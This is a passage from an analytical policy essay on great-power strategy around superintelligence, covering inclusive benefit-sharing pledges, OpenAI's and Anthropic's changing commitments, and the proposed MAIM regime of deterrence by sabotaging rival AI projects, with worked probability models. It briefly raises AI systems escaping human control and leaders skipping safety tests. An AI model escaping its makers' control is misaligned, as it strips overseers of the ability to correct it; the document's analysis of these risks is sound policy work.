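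Sharing also appeals to self-interest, because the gains could be so large. Bostrom notes that there is more than one galaxy for every person alive, and that most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to two great powers. Each holds 10 units of resources and has an even chance of ending up with 10,000, leaving the other with 1. If every tenfold increase is worth the same to them, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is a hundred times more than 1 and a hundred times less than 10,000. An even split would give them 5,000 each. Even a power with a 90% chance of winning would value the gamble at only about 4,000, so it would also prefer an even split.

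Some people would still want more than their share. Bostrom concedes that many people care about rank, and no amount of wealth can put everybody first. He adds that future wealth might buy longer lives or better minds, which would give even the very rich a reason to want more. A government that wants its country to remain a great power cares about rank almost by definition.

People may also disagree about what an equal share is. In a comment on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of his proposal, a reader objects that giving everyone equal weight would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which the reader thinks is an odd way to remove conflict. The same objection applies to states. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and about a quarter of its economic output, so an American leader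 would give up a great deal if every person had equal weight. China has about a sixth of both. Russia has less than 2% of the people but more than two-fifths of the nuclear warheads. Equal weight might be acceptable to China, but it would offer Russia little in exchange for its current power. IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack a leading project, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

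### Why rivals may not believe it

Delaney accepts that a share in the abundance from superintelligence would be much more attractive to a rival than risking nuclear war. But he thinks the rival can't count on getting that share. Once the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody outside can punish it for breaking its word, and the leader may prefer to keep the gains, or at least the control, for itself. Rivals can foresee this while they are still able to attack, so they discount the promise and stay as afraid as before.

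Each step of this argument is open to question, starting with the claim that success frees the leader from punishment. Forethought agrees that sanctions and a damaged reputation would not deter a state that could win outright by breaking a deal. But rivals disagree about whether superintelligence would bring such an advantage, and a leader without one would still need trading partners and allies. IAPS distinguishes an advantage that lets a state prevail over any opponent from one that lets it prevail while sacrificing almost nothing. A leader might be sure of beating China and still not want to lose a city, or to divert resources from very rapid growth at home. Patell and Guest add that even a dominant state would lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have been admired and rich, but they doubt that this loss alone would make a promise credible.

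A leader that nobody can punish may still not want to exclude anyone, because it would give up so little by sharing. Suppose the winner in Forethought's example gives 5% of its 10,000 units to the loser. The loser's holdings rise from 1 unit to about 500, which is nearly nine doublings, while the winner loses less than a tenth of one doubling. A winner that cared about the loser's welfare even 1% as much as its own would make the gift. Bostrom points out that the project gives up even less by sharing if it starts with many partners. If 90% of people already belong to it, the members give up no more than a tenth of what they have to bring in everyone else.

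This reasoning is more convincing for wealth than for power. A leader can send a rival medicines, energy and money without endangering itself, but a rival that receives advanced AI or keeps a large army could later become a threat. A leader could therefore be generous with consumer goods and still refuse to share control. In *Superintelligence 28*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, one commenter predicts that everyone will favour the common good until somebody gains an advantage, and that the winner will then be unlikely to share, particularly with competitors and enemies. This prediction is too sweeping about benefits, since rich states do give aid to poor ones, but it is a reasonable guess about military power.

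Excluding others would also be easier because the inclusive part may come last. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky judges his proposal too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. He thinks the first system should carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and the inclusive design should wait for a second. When rivals lose the ability to resist, the leader would therefore have a powerful AI that follows its orders and a promise to build a fairer one later. Moscow objected to a similar sequence in the Baruch Plan.

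Yudkowsky sees the danger and suggests setting up ways to hold later builders to the plan. But he also proposes a safeguard in case most people's considered wishes turn out to be terrible. Those who contributed to the project would have a veto over the result, based on the AI's estimate of their own considered wishes. The builders have an understandable reason to want this veto, but to a rival it would look like an exception to the promise that everyone counts equally.

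Whether the leader will break its promise depends on what it wants. In the earlier model, A was going to ask for more next year because it wanted as much of the pie as its strength could win. A leader that truly wants everyone to share in the benefits has no such motive, and would keep its promise without enforcement. Such a leader has no commitment problem, but it still has an information problem, because rivals cannot see its motives. Patell and Guest make the same distinction when they say that if convincing information about American intentions would be enough to prevent a war, the United States doesn't also need to change its own incentives.

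A rival can learn little about those motives from the pledge, since a leader that planned to exclude everyone would also want to avoid an attack in the meantime. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the leader is sincere. If every leader would make the pledge, sincere or not, hearing it leaves the estimate at 60%. If instead one in five insincere leaders would refuse, perhaps for fear of looking weak at home, the estimate rises to 65%. Even if the rival correctly judges the leader to be sincere, sincere leaders can later change their minds or lose office.

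### How much trust is enough

A rival that doubts the leader may still do better by waiting, because attacking is dangerous too. An illustrative rule shows how much trust it needs. Let *s* be what the rival gets if the leader keeps the pledge, *r* what it gets if the leader breaks the pledge, and *a* what it can expect from acting now, after allowing for failure and retaliation. If *t* is the probability that the leader will keep its word, waiting is worth *ts* + (1 − *t*)*r*. The rival waits if this is more than *a*, which means

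*t* > (*a* − *r*)/(*s* − *r*).

Suppose the total value at stake is 1, and the rival gets 0.5 if the leader keeps its pledge and 0.05 if the leader breaks it. If acting now is worth 0.3, the rival will wait only if it thinks the chance that the leader will keep the pledge is above 0.25/0.45, or about 56%. If acting now is worth only 0.1, because sabotage would probably fail or could lead to nuclear war, the threshold falls to about 11%, so the rival could wait even if it thought the leader was probably lying.

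| What acting now is worth to the rival | Trust needed if a kept pledge is worth 0.2 | Trust needed if it is worth 0.5 | Trust needed if it is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 11% | 7% |
| 0.2 | Complete trust only breaks even | 33% | 20% |
| 0.3 | No amount is enough | 56% | 33% |
| 0.4 | No amount is enough | 78% | 47% |

A more generous promise can therefore make up for some lack of trust, as long as the extra generosity doesn't make the promise harder to believe. The table also shows that the leader needs less trust if it makes an attack less rewarding, for example by spreading its data centres over many sites.

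A pledge can change a rival's decision even if the rival isn't sure the leader will keep it, but this doesn't mean that pledges often prevent attacks. Suppose a rival puts the chance of fair treatment at 50% before the pledge and 60% afterwards. If fair treatment is worth 0.5 to the rival and unfair treatment 0.05, the pledge raises the value of waiting from 0.275 to 0.32. It changes the decision only if attacking now is worth something between those two figures. Below 0.275 the rival would have waited anyway, and above 0.32 it attacks despite the pledge. To affect more cases, the leader has to raise trust by much more than ten points, and words alone are unlikely to do that.

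A rival's other doubts can also lower the risk it sees. Patell and Guest point out that a government might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries. If China put these chances at 50%, 60% and 40%, it would see a 12% chance of destruction, and a pledge that halved the last figure would reduce this to 6%. If China were certain of the first two, the same pledge would reduce the chance from 40% to 20%. The pledge therefore lowers the perceived risk by the most percentage points for the governments that take superintelligence most seriously. Patell and Guest add that a rival that expects to catch up needs the leader's restraint to last only until it does.

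The rule assumes that the rival must act now or never, which fits a rival that thinks its last chance is approaching. A rival that could attack just as well in a year would have reason to wait and learn more about the leader, even if its trust in the leader was below the threshold. The rule also leaves out the danger that the leader will lose control of its AI.

### When the promise is kept and the government still falls

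The analysis so far treats the rival as a single actor that gains or loses as a whole. But an inclusive pledge is a promise to people, and it is governments that decide whether to attack. Suppose an American company builds superintelligence and keeps its word. People in China live longer, become much richer and can say what they like. They also stop needing, or stop tolerating, the Communist Party. This would fulfil the pledge, but under IAPS's definition China would be almost totally disempowered.

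Under the waiting rule, the leadership needs much more trust in the promise than the population does. Suppose that for the population a kept pledge is worth 0.5, a broken one 0.05 and an attack 0.1. The population then needs to be only 11% sure of the promise to prefer waiting. Suppose also that a kept pledge is worth only 0.12 to the leadership, since its members would be comfortable but out of power. With the other figures unchanged, they need to be 71% sure. If an attack that preserved their rule were worth 0.3 to them, no amount of trust would be enough, because even a kept pledge would be worth less to them than attacking.

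The leaders' loss should matter more, because they give the orders. Powell gives a similar example, in which a governing party prefers a war that its country would rather avoid. But leaders who start a war also risk their own position. General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led Argentina's military government when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost power within days of the surrender. A failed attack on a superpower's data centres could be just as damaging to those who ordered it, and a nuclear war might kill them. If an attack is worth less than 0.05 to the leadership, the leadership will wait, even though it expects to lose power eventually.

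An inclusive promise can alarm a government more than a plain statement of national interest. In 1947 the United States invited the Soviet Union and the countries of eastern Europe to join the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for rebuilding Europe. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, walked out of the talks, and Moscow made Czechoslovakia withdraw its acceptance. The aid would have helped people in those countries, but it came with economic cooperation that Stalin saw as a threat to his control of the region. Washington may have expected him to refuse, but a sincere offer would have raised the same problem. A rival government could see a similar threat in AI that offered its citizens free medical advice, education and uncensored news.

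The leader might try to reassure rulers by promising to leave them in office or at least let them retire safely. The case of Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, would give them reason to doubt such a promise. He gave up power in 2003 in return for asylum in Nigeria, which handed him over in 2006, and a UN-backed court later sentenced him to fifty years in prison. Beijing would also consider how the United States has treated hostile governments. IAPS cites past American attempts at regime change as a reason for Chinese distrust, and regime change was among the stated aims of the 2026 war against Iran.

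A promise to leave foreign governments in place would also conflict with a promise to serve everyone. Some Chinese citizens want the Communist Party out of power, and an AI that protected its rule would not be serving them. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky's design could lead to almost any political arrangement, including a democratic world government, depending on what humanity wanted. No existing government could be sure of surviving under that design. Patell and Guest discuss a more modest promise not to threaten the survival of other countries. A government that fears for its own position would probably find this promise more reassuring, even though it offers that government's citizens less.

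Dictators would object, but a democratic public could also regard a kept promise as a defeat. If China were in the lead and promised to treat Americans generously, many Americans would still refuse to let a foreign AI run their country. Bostrom acknowledges that people might resent losing autonomy even under a perfectly benevolent superintelligence. Rulers and their populations would probably still disagree most about such a promise in autocracies.

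### Promises by companies and promises by states

The best-known inclusive pledge in AI came from a company, OpenAI. In its 2018 Charter, it promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that would harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first.

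OpenAI partly backed the promise with money. When it took on investors in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Bostrom had suggested a similar "windfall clause", under which a firm would share any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year among all of humanity. He argued that adopting the clause would cost a firm almost nothing, because the firm was so unlikely ever to earn that much.

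That is also a weakness, since a promise that costs nothing at first becomes expensive just when it starts to matter. In October 2025, with investors valuing the company at about $500 billion, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap. It had argued that it needed a conventional structure to raise enough money. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's board and a stake of about 26%, worth about $130 billion, so the public did not lose everything. But a foreign government that had relied on the cap would have learned that OpenAI could remove it without asking anyone abroad.

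Anthropic has changed its commitments too. A policy it introduced in 2023 required it to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on. Although this promise was about safety rather than sharing, it is relevant to inclusive pledges because competition made it hard to keep, and competition is likely to be most intense shortly before somebody reaches superintelligence.

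Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect its mission from commercial pressure. The trustees, who may not directly hold company stock, elect a majority of the board. The trust probably makes sudden changes of policy harder, but a rival government has no vote, and the company's owners can still change the rules. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

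A company's own government can also press it to change course. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

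Foreign governments could draw different lessons from the dispute. Anthropic accepted serious losses rather than give up its limits, which is better evidence of its sincerity than any statement of values. But the first limit protects Americans, and neither limit would stop the United States from using AI to overpower a rival. The dispute also showed how strongly the U.S. government would object to a company setting limits on military use. OpenAI had removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024.

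A rival therefore has to trust both the company and the government behind it. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the company will keep an inclusive pledge, and a 70% chance that Washington will let it, the combined chance is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. That is about the level at which the rival was indifferent between waiting and an attack worth 0.3. If the rival became certain of either one, the combined chance would rise only as far as the other figure.

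The need for the government's consent does have an advantage for the rest of the world. A company that has outstripped its competitors is still subject to its own country's laws, unless its AI has become powerful enough to defy the state. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, for example, reviewed OpenAI's restructuring and attached conditions to it. Such officials could in principle force a company to honour a charitable purpose when no foreign government could. But they answer to American voters, and would have little reason to act if the company broke a promise to people in China.

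A state's pledge covers more of what rivals fear than a company's does, because the state controls the armed forces. The state can also override a company that wants to keep the benefits for its shareholders. But no higher domestic authority would enforce a state's promise to foreigners, and the next government may not want to keep it, as when the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. A joint pledge by the company and the government would be better than a promise from either alone, but only if it stated what each would do when the other wanted to break it.

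### What rival companies can do

Companies that fall behind cannot lawfully sabotage the leader, but they can obstruct it in other ways. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later founded its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024 and accused it of abandoning its mission. In December 2024 Meta, another competitor, asked California's attorney general to block OpenAI's restructuring. In February 2025 Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, which OpenAI's board rejected. OpenAI's inclusive pledge let these companies say, when they opposed it, that they were defending the public and not only their own business.

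Companies can also hire away the leader's researchers or train their models on its outputs. Bostrom suggests that competing firms could merge or invest in each other, which would give each a stake in the other's success. A company might persuade its government that the leader is a danger to the country. This may be its most consequential option if the company and the leader are in different countries, because a government can order sabotage that a company cannot.

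Bostrom expects a contest between companies to cause less direct destruction than one between states. He thinks most of the harm would come from neglected precautions. In a simple model he describes, several equally able teams race to build superintelligence and the team that spends least on safety wins, so they all end up spending nothing on it. The danger falls if the teams have less to lose from being beaten, and a pledge to serve everyone could reduce that loss.

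Suppose a company has a 30% chance of beating the leader if it takes proper precautions and a 40% chance if it skips them. If it skips them and wins, its AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The company values winning safely at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. If losing is also worth 0, taking precautions is worth 0.30 and skipping them is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the company skips them. If the leader would share enough to make losing worth 0.5, taking precautions is worth 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 and skipping them is worth 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62, so the company takes the precautions.

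The pledge can work even if the company doesn't fully trust the leader. The company prefers to be careful as long as losing is worth more than 0.2 on average, so 40% trust in the pledge is enough. The same reasoning could make a rival state's developers more careful, even if their government still considered sabotage. But it assumes that the leader is careful too. A company that thought the leader was reckless might cut corners to overtake it, however generous the leader's promise.

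## Mutual assured AI malfunction: a standing threat of sabotage

A rival that doesn't trust an inclusive pledge can try to stop the leader from becoming strong enough to break it. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of Scale AI) proposed a system of deterrence based on that possibility. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each great power would warn the others that it would sabotage any bid for sole control of superintelligence. If they all believe these warnings, nobody makes a bid and no sabotage is needed.

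As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recounts, Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international ban on further development of frontier AI, with participating countries willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His proposal was similar, but it used force to back up an agreement, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start with the threats and hope that agreements will follow.

### What the proposal involves

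*Superintelligence Strategy* applies the threat to AI projects that could overturn the balance of power or escape their makers' control. The leading example is an "intelligence recursion", or fully automated AI research. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes this from the current use of AI to assist human researchers. The hope is that countries could keep using AI in hospitals and businesses without provoking anyone.

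The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A state would begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis, who wrote the analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that escalating in steps gives the target several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough before trying harsher ones.

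Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, and to keep discussing those limits as the technology changes. Governments would avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals inferred hostile intent. Over time they would also accept inspections. IAPS adds that supporters of such a regime should want data centres in remote places, away from essential civilian and military infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

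### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make two claims that readers have often confused. The first is that great powers will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone plans it. The second is that governments should preserve and organise this situation because it is safer than an unrestrained race. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the superpowers' current situation, but in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proposal's supporters say only that they "expect it will become the default regime".

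There is a good case for a weak version of the forecast. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI developers, and that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of a military cyber command's job. But a secret capability doesn't deter anyone, because deterrence requires the leader to expect sabotage and change its plans as a result. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that governments do not yet operate on these principles.

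The recommendation could still be sound if the forecast turned out to be wrong. One defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, says a powerful state could currently cripple a rival's project because advanced AI needs so much hardware in one place. If later projects needed less hardware or became easier to hide, the defender says, governments would have to work to keep them vulnerable. This is a lot to ask of a government, since it would be leaving its most valuable technology open to attack by its main rival.

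### Sabotage in place of trust

The argument for MAIM starts from the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. *Against racing to AGI* similarly finds preventive war most plausible when a state's adversaries cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI to dominate it. If the leader cannot be held to its promises after power has shifted, the rival's best protection is to prevent the shift.

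MAIM therefore resembles the bargain that Chadefaux described, in which a rising state accepts a limit on its future strength. But the leader would hand nothing over, so only the threat of sabotage would keep it within that limit.

Sabotage also makes much smaller shifts in power worth resisting, because it is far less destructive than war. In the earlier example, where war destroys a fifth of the pie, B goes to war only if A's chance of winning will rise by more than 25 percentage points. Postponing a rise of *Δ* by a year is worth 0.8*Δ* of a pie to B. Suppose B can mount a covert operation with a 50% chance of delaying A by six months, and would lose 0.02 of a pie by doing so, allowing for likely reprisals. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8*Δ* = 0.2*Δ*, so the operation is worthwhile for any rise above 10 percentage points.

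That threshold depends heavily on the operation's chance of success and its risk of escalation. If A's data centres are protected well enough to cut the chance of success to 10%, B will attempt sabotage only to prevent a rise of more than 50 points. If the chance of success stays at 50% but the operation carries a 1% risk of a nuclear war that would lose B five years' pies, the expected loss grows from 0.02 to 0.07 and the threshold becomes 35 points. Sabotage with a low expected loss is therefore likely only as long as the saboteur is confident that it won't escalate.

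### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under nuclear deterrence, both sides keep their weapons and threaten to punish the other for using them. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival from acquiring a capability at all, so they would attack before the rival had harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption, although by the usual definitions it is prevention.

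Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and doubt that AI sabotage shares them.

| What makes nuclear deterrence work | Why AI sabotage may be different |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger | AI improves in small steps, with no obvious point at which to act |
| The victim can see the missiles coming | A rival may not see an AI project or be able to judge how dangerous it is |
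| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help attackers disguise themselves |
| The victim's forces survive to retaliate | Nobody knows whether they would survive an attack that used advanced AI |
| Retaliation is almost certain to do terrible damage | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild |
| Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves | AI systems may escape human control |
| Both sides understand all of this | Governments do not yet think in these terms |

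Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism applies the standards of a different kind of deterrence to MAIM. A state that disrupts a dangerous project before its completion doesn't need forces that could survive an attack by the finished system. It also doesn't matter much who carried out the sabotage, because the prospect of losing the project is a deterrent either way.

The reply deals well with retaliation and partly with attribution. But it gives more importance to the doubts about whether a country can see the danger and whether sabotage would succeed. A country under nuclear attack knows that something has happened, whereas a country that wants to stop a project early has to judge the danger from outside, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) stresses. If sabotage fails, MAIM includes no other option short of a wider conflict.

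Michael Mazarr, writing for RAND, makes the more basic objection that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. He thinks the superpowers avoided direct war because neither could strike first and escape retaliation. Under MAIM, each side keeps a first strike ready and promises to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja might answer that the strike would hit data centres rather than cities. That makes it less terrible than a nuclear first strike, but also easier for a government to consider.

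In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The comparison also shows how prevention differs from deterrence. The attacks destroyed much of what Iran had built, but Iran had built it despite years of threats, so deterrence had already failed. A fairer test of deterrence would include countries that never started a nuclear programme because they expected an attack, though those are much harder to count.

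Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement, so it does not have to last as long as nuclear deterrence has. That makes the proposal more modest than its name suggests, but governments would understand the technology least during those years.

### Two promises the threat depends on

The economist Thomas Schelling, who did much to develop deterrence theory, pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if it comes with an assurance not to shoot someone who stops. MAIM needs both the threat and the assurance. The leader has to believe that rivals will sabotage its project if it bids for dominance and leave it alone if it holds back.

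The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would be dangerous. If the United States pressed on, China would face the same risk of war as before it made the threat, and it might decide to live with American superintelligence. Escalating gradually could help, since a country that has already carried out minor sabotage has shown that it is willing to act.

The assurance has received less attention. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argue that a country would lose about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. A simple example shows when this is right. Suppose the leader values a successful race to superintelligence at 0.5, a sabotaged one at −0.05 because of the wasted investment, and giving up AI development altogether at 0. It then does better to race unless sabotage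 is at least 91% likely to succeed (0.5/0.55). A 50% chance of sabotage would deter it only if the penalty for being caught were as large as the value of a successful race.

The leader has a better option if it can keep developing AI within agreed limits. Suppose this is worth 0.3. With a 50% chance of sabotage, racing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225, so the leader accepts the limits. But if its rivals are just as likely to sabotage the restrained project, restraint is worth only 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, and the leader races. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance of sabotage under restraint is below about 21%. In this example, a convincing assurance that rivals won't sabotage a restrained project makes up for a lot of doubt about whether sabotage would work.

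Rivals would have reason to break their assurance that a leader that keeps within the limits will not be sabotaged. A leader that had stopped could start again in secret, and each month of further sabotage would help a follower catch up. Being able to act covertly makes this more tempting. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that the threat works even if nobody can trace an attack, but the assurance does not, because a leader that keeps within the limits and still sees its training runs fail without explanation may conclude that restraint offers no protection.

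Vulnerability to sabotage could also give rivals leverage over the leader on other matters. A government able to disrupt another country's most valuable industry might demand trade concessions or a free hand over Taiwan. MIRI notes that states might have to threaten targets unconnected with dangerous AI to obtain the inspections that MAIM requires, and that the targets would have good reason to resist such blackmail. The leader would have to rely on its rivals not to exploit their advantage, just as rivals must already rely on the leader under an inclusive pledge.

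### Delaney's estimate

In his analysis for IAPS, Oscar Delaney breaks the forecast into three premises and estimates how likely each is if the previous ones are true. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

Delaney thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. He expects Chinese intelligence to follow American developers closely, and he thinks an intelligence explosion would probably last for months or years, long enough for China to notice. A much faster one could take China by surprise, while a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead. He also sees reasons to doubt that China will expect disempowerment. A larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that current language models will lead to superintelligence.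 The *Qiushi* essay of 2026 suggests that this scepticism is not universal. Even very good spies can report only what a laboratory has built, so China would still have to guess how it would affect the balance of power.

If China expects to be disempowered, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage. China's strongest motive would be distrust of how the United States would treat it afterwards. But it would fear retaliation. It might also hope to keep up by stealing American models, although it might have too few chips to compete even then. Governments are used to cyberattacks but not to missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects, so China would be more reluctant to use missiles. Delaney thinks this reluctance would weaken if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

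Delaney then gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He thinks the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance. China would probably accept limits too, since a government frightened enough of superintelligence to attack should also be willing to slow its own development. American leaders could save face by saying that they were slowing down for safety. But hawks might win the argument in Washington, or officials might dismiss the threats because so many of China's "final warnings" have had little consequence. The United States might also find ways to continue development despite the sabotage. Even then, it might be reluctant to use its models in a war if it suspected that China had tampered with them.

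Multiplying the three figures gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The figures also imply how likely each kind of failure is.

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay but the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

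The 17% is the most worrying figure, because it means the United States would be determined to continue after four in ten cases of effective sabotage. Not all of these cases would end in war, since the United States might rebuild in safer places, but they would still leave two nuclear powers in open confrontation.

Delaney's definition of success is also generous, because it counts a six-month delay even though the conclusion he is testing is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. In another respect the definition is too strict. If the threat were so convincing that the United States never tried to race, China would have nothing to sabotage, and the premise about sabotage would fail even though the threat had worked completely. The estimates are personal judgements, and modest changes to them have a large effect on the result. Raising each by ten percentage points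 gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja think current AI development is very vulnerable to disruption. It needs hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Developers could fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and money they would rather spend on the race.

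The critics mostly accept that sabotage could do damage but doubt that it could stop a determined state. One reason is RAND's point that neither superpower could hit enough targets without nuclear weapons. MIRI adds that developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, too, only slowed Iran down. Abecassis has seen players in strategy exercises repeatedly use covert sabotage, with the United States and China each slowing the other down, but he had not yet seen it halt development. He admits that the sample is small, and the rules of the exercise limit how effective players can be.

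*Against racing to AGI* gives a further reason to expect sabotage to delay progress rather than end it. Even if particular data centres were sabotaged, researchers would keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power, and chips would keep improving. Eventually a developer might not need a large data centre to pass today's frontier. States have also rarely managed very damaging cyberattacks, even in wars involving the most capable states. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still considered it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

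MIRI doubts that the prospect of a delay would deter a state that hoped to dominate the world, and the arithmetic of the 91% threshold supports that doubt. But a delay may be very useful to a state that is behind. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If the measure of capability doubled every month during an intelligence explosion, that gap would be a factor of 64. A six-month stoppage in the United States could close it if China had enough chips to keep going. Sabotage might therefore protect China from American dominance even if it deterred nobody. It would then be a way of racing, and American officials would have strong reason to retaliate in kind.

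Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. Threats against fully automated AI research could push that state towards safer methods, and guarding against sabotage would use up its resources and slow it down. If it protected its project and refused all negotiation, other states would have evidence of its intentions.

That last inference seems weak. A developer might want strong protection against criminals, terrorists or thieves, or because rivals had threatened to attack it. Elsewhere at RAND, Frelinger and Mueller recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient to make conflict less likely. So if American engineers moved a data centre into a mountain on RAND's advice, a Chinese government following Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning might treat it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

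### Escalation

Sabotage carries little risk only if the victim doesn't respond with something much worse. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja mention similar American warnings for a different purpose, to show that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. They note that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This point is reasonable, but if vague threats of retaliation have protected the grid, they could also protect American data centres, and MAIM would then lack the credible threat of sabotage it depends on.

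Better cyber defences could make the situation more dangerous. Frontier projects may soon be able to use many AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. The regime also depends on everyone knowing its rules, which some officials might not understand.

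In his essay for RAND, Mazarr quotes the expectation he shared with his colleagues that each side would watch the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia". He adds that the threat of sabotage could encourage haste. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might be able to prevent any further attack, so rivals would have the most reason to attack, and the leading state the most reason to hurry, just before it succeeded. If the leading state expected sabotage, it might skip safety tests then, which would increase the danger of losing control.

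Hendrycks and Khoja respond that their critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from any race to superintelligence. They argue that governments would misjudge each other's progress and panic at sudden breakthroughs whether or not anyone called the situation MAIM. They think MAIM brings some order to these pressures, because states would have warned each other and tried milder measures first. They even say that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures.

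The reply is convincing only if attacks are likely anyway. Burdette and Demelash judged preventive war over AGI unlikely because so many conditions have to hold at once. If they are right, teaching governments to see data centres as legitimate targets could increase a danger that would otherwise have stayed small. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to resort to sabotage on their own, in which case it is better for them to agree on an escalation ladder beforehand. Neither side can easily test its view, because the governments concerned have not yet faced a rival on the brink of superintelligence.

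### Self-defence or coercion

Rehman and colleagues also object that threatening to sabotage another country's AI development is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this describes the bid for dominance better than the response to it. They argue that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence is trying to put every other state at its mercy, and that others may treat this as an act of war. They consider sabotage a proportionate form of self-defence, particularly if the alternative is a power that can use nuclear weapons without fear of retaliation.

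International law gives limited support to states that threaten sabotage. The UN Charter prohibits both the threat and use of force, with an exception for self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers extend the exception to imminent attacks, but training an AI model is not an attack, and the harm might be years away or never come. When Israel argued that national survival justified bombing the Osirak reactor, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. A cyber operation that only slowed a training run might not count as force at all, so milder forms of sabotage are easier to defend than more severe ones.

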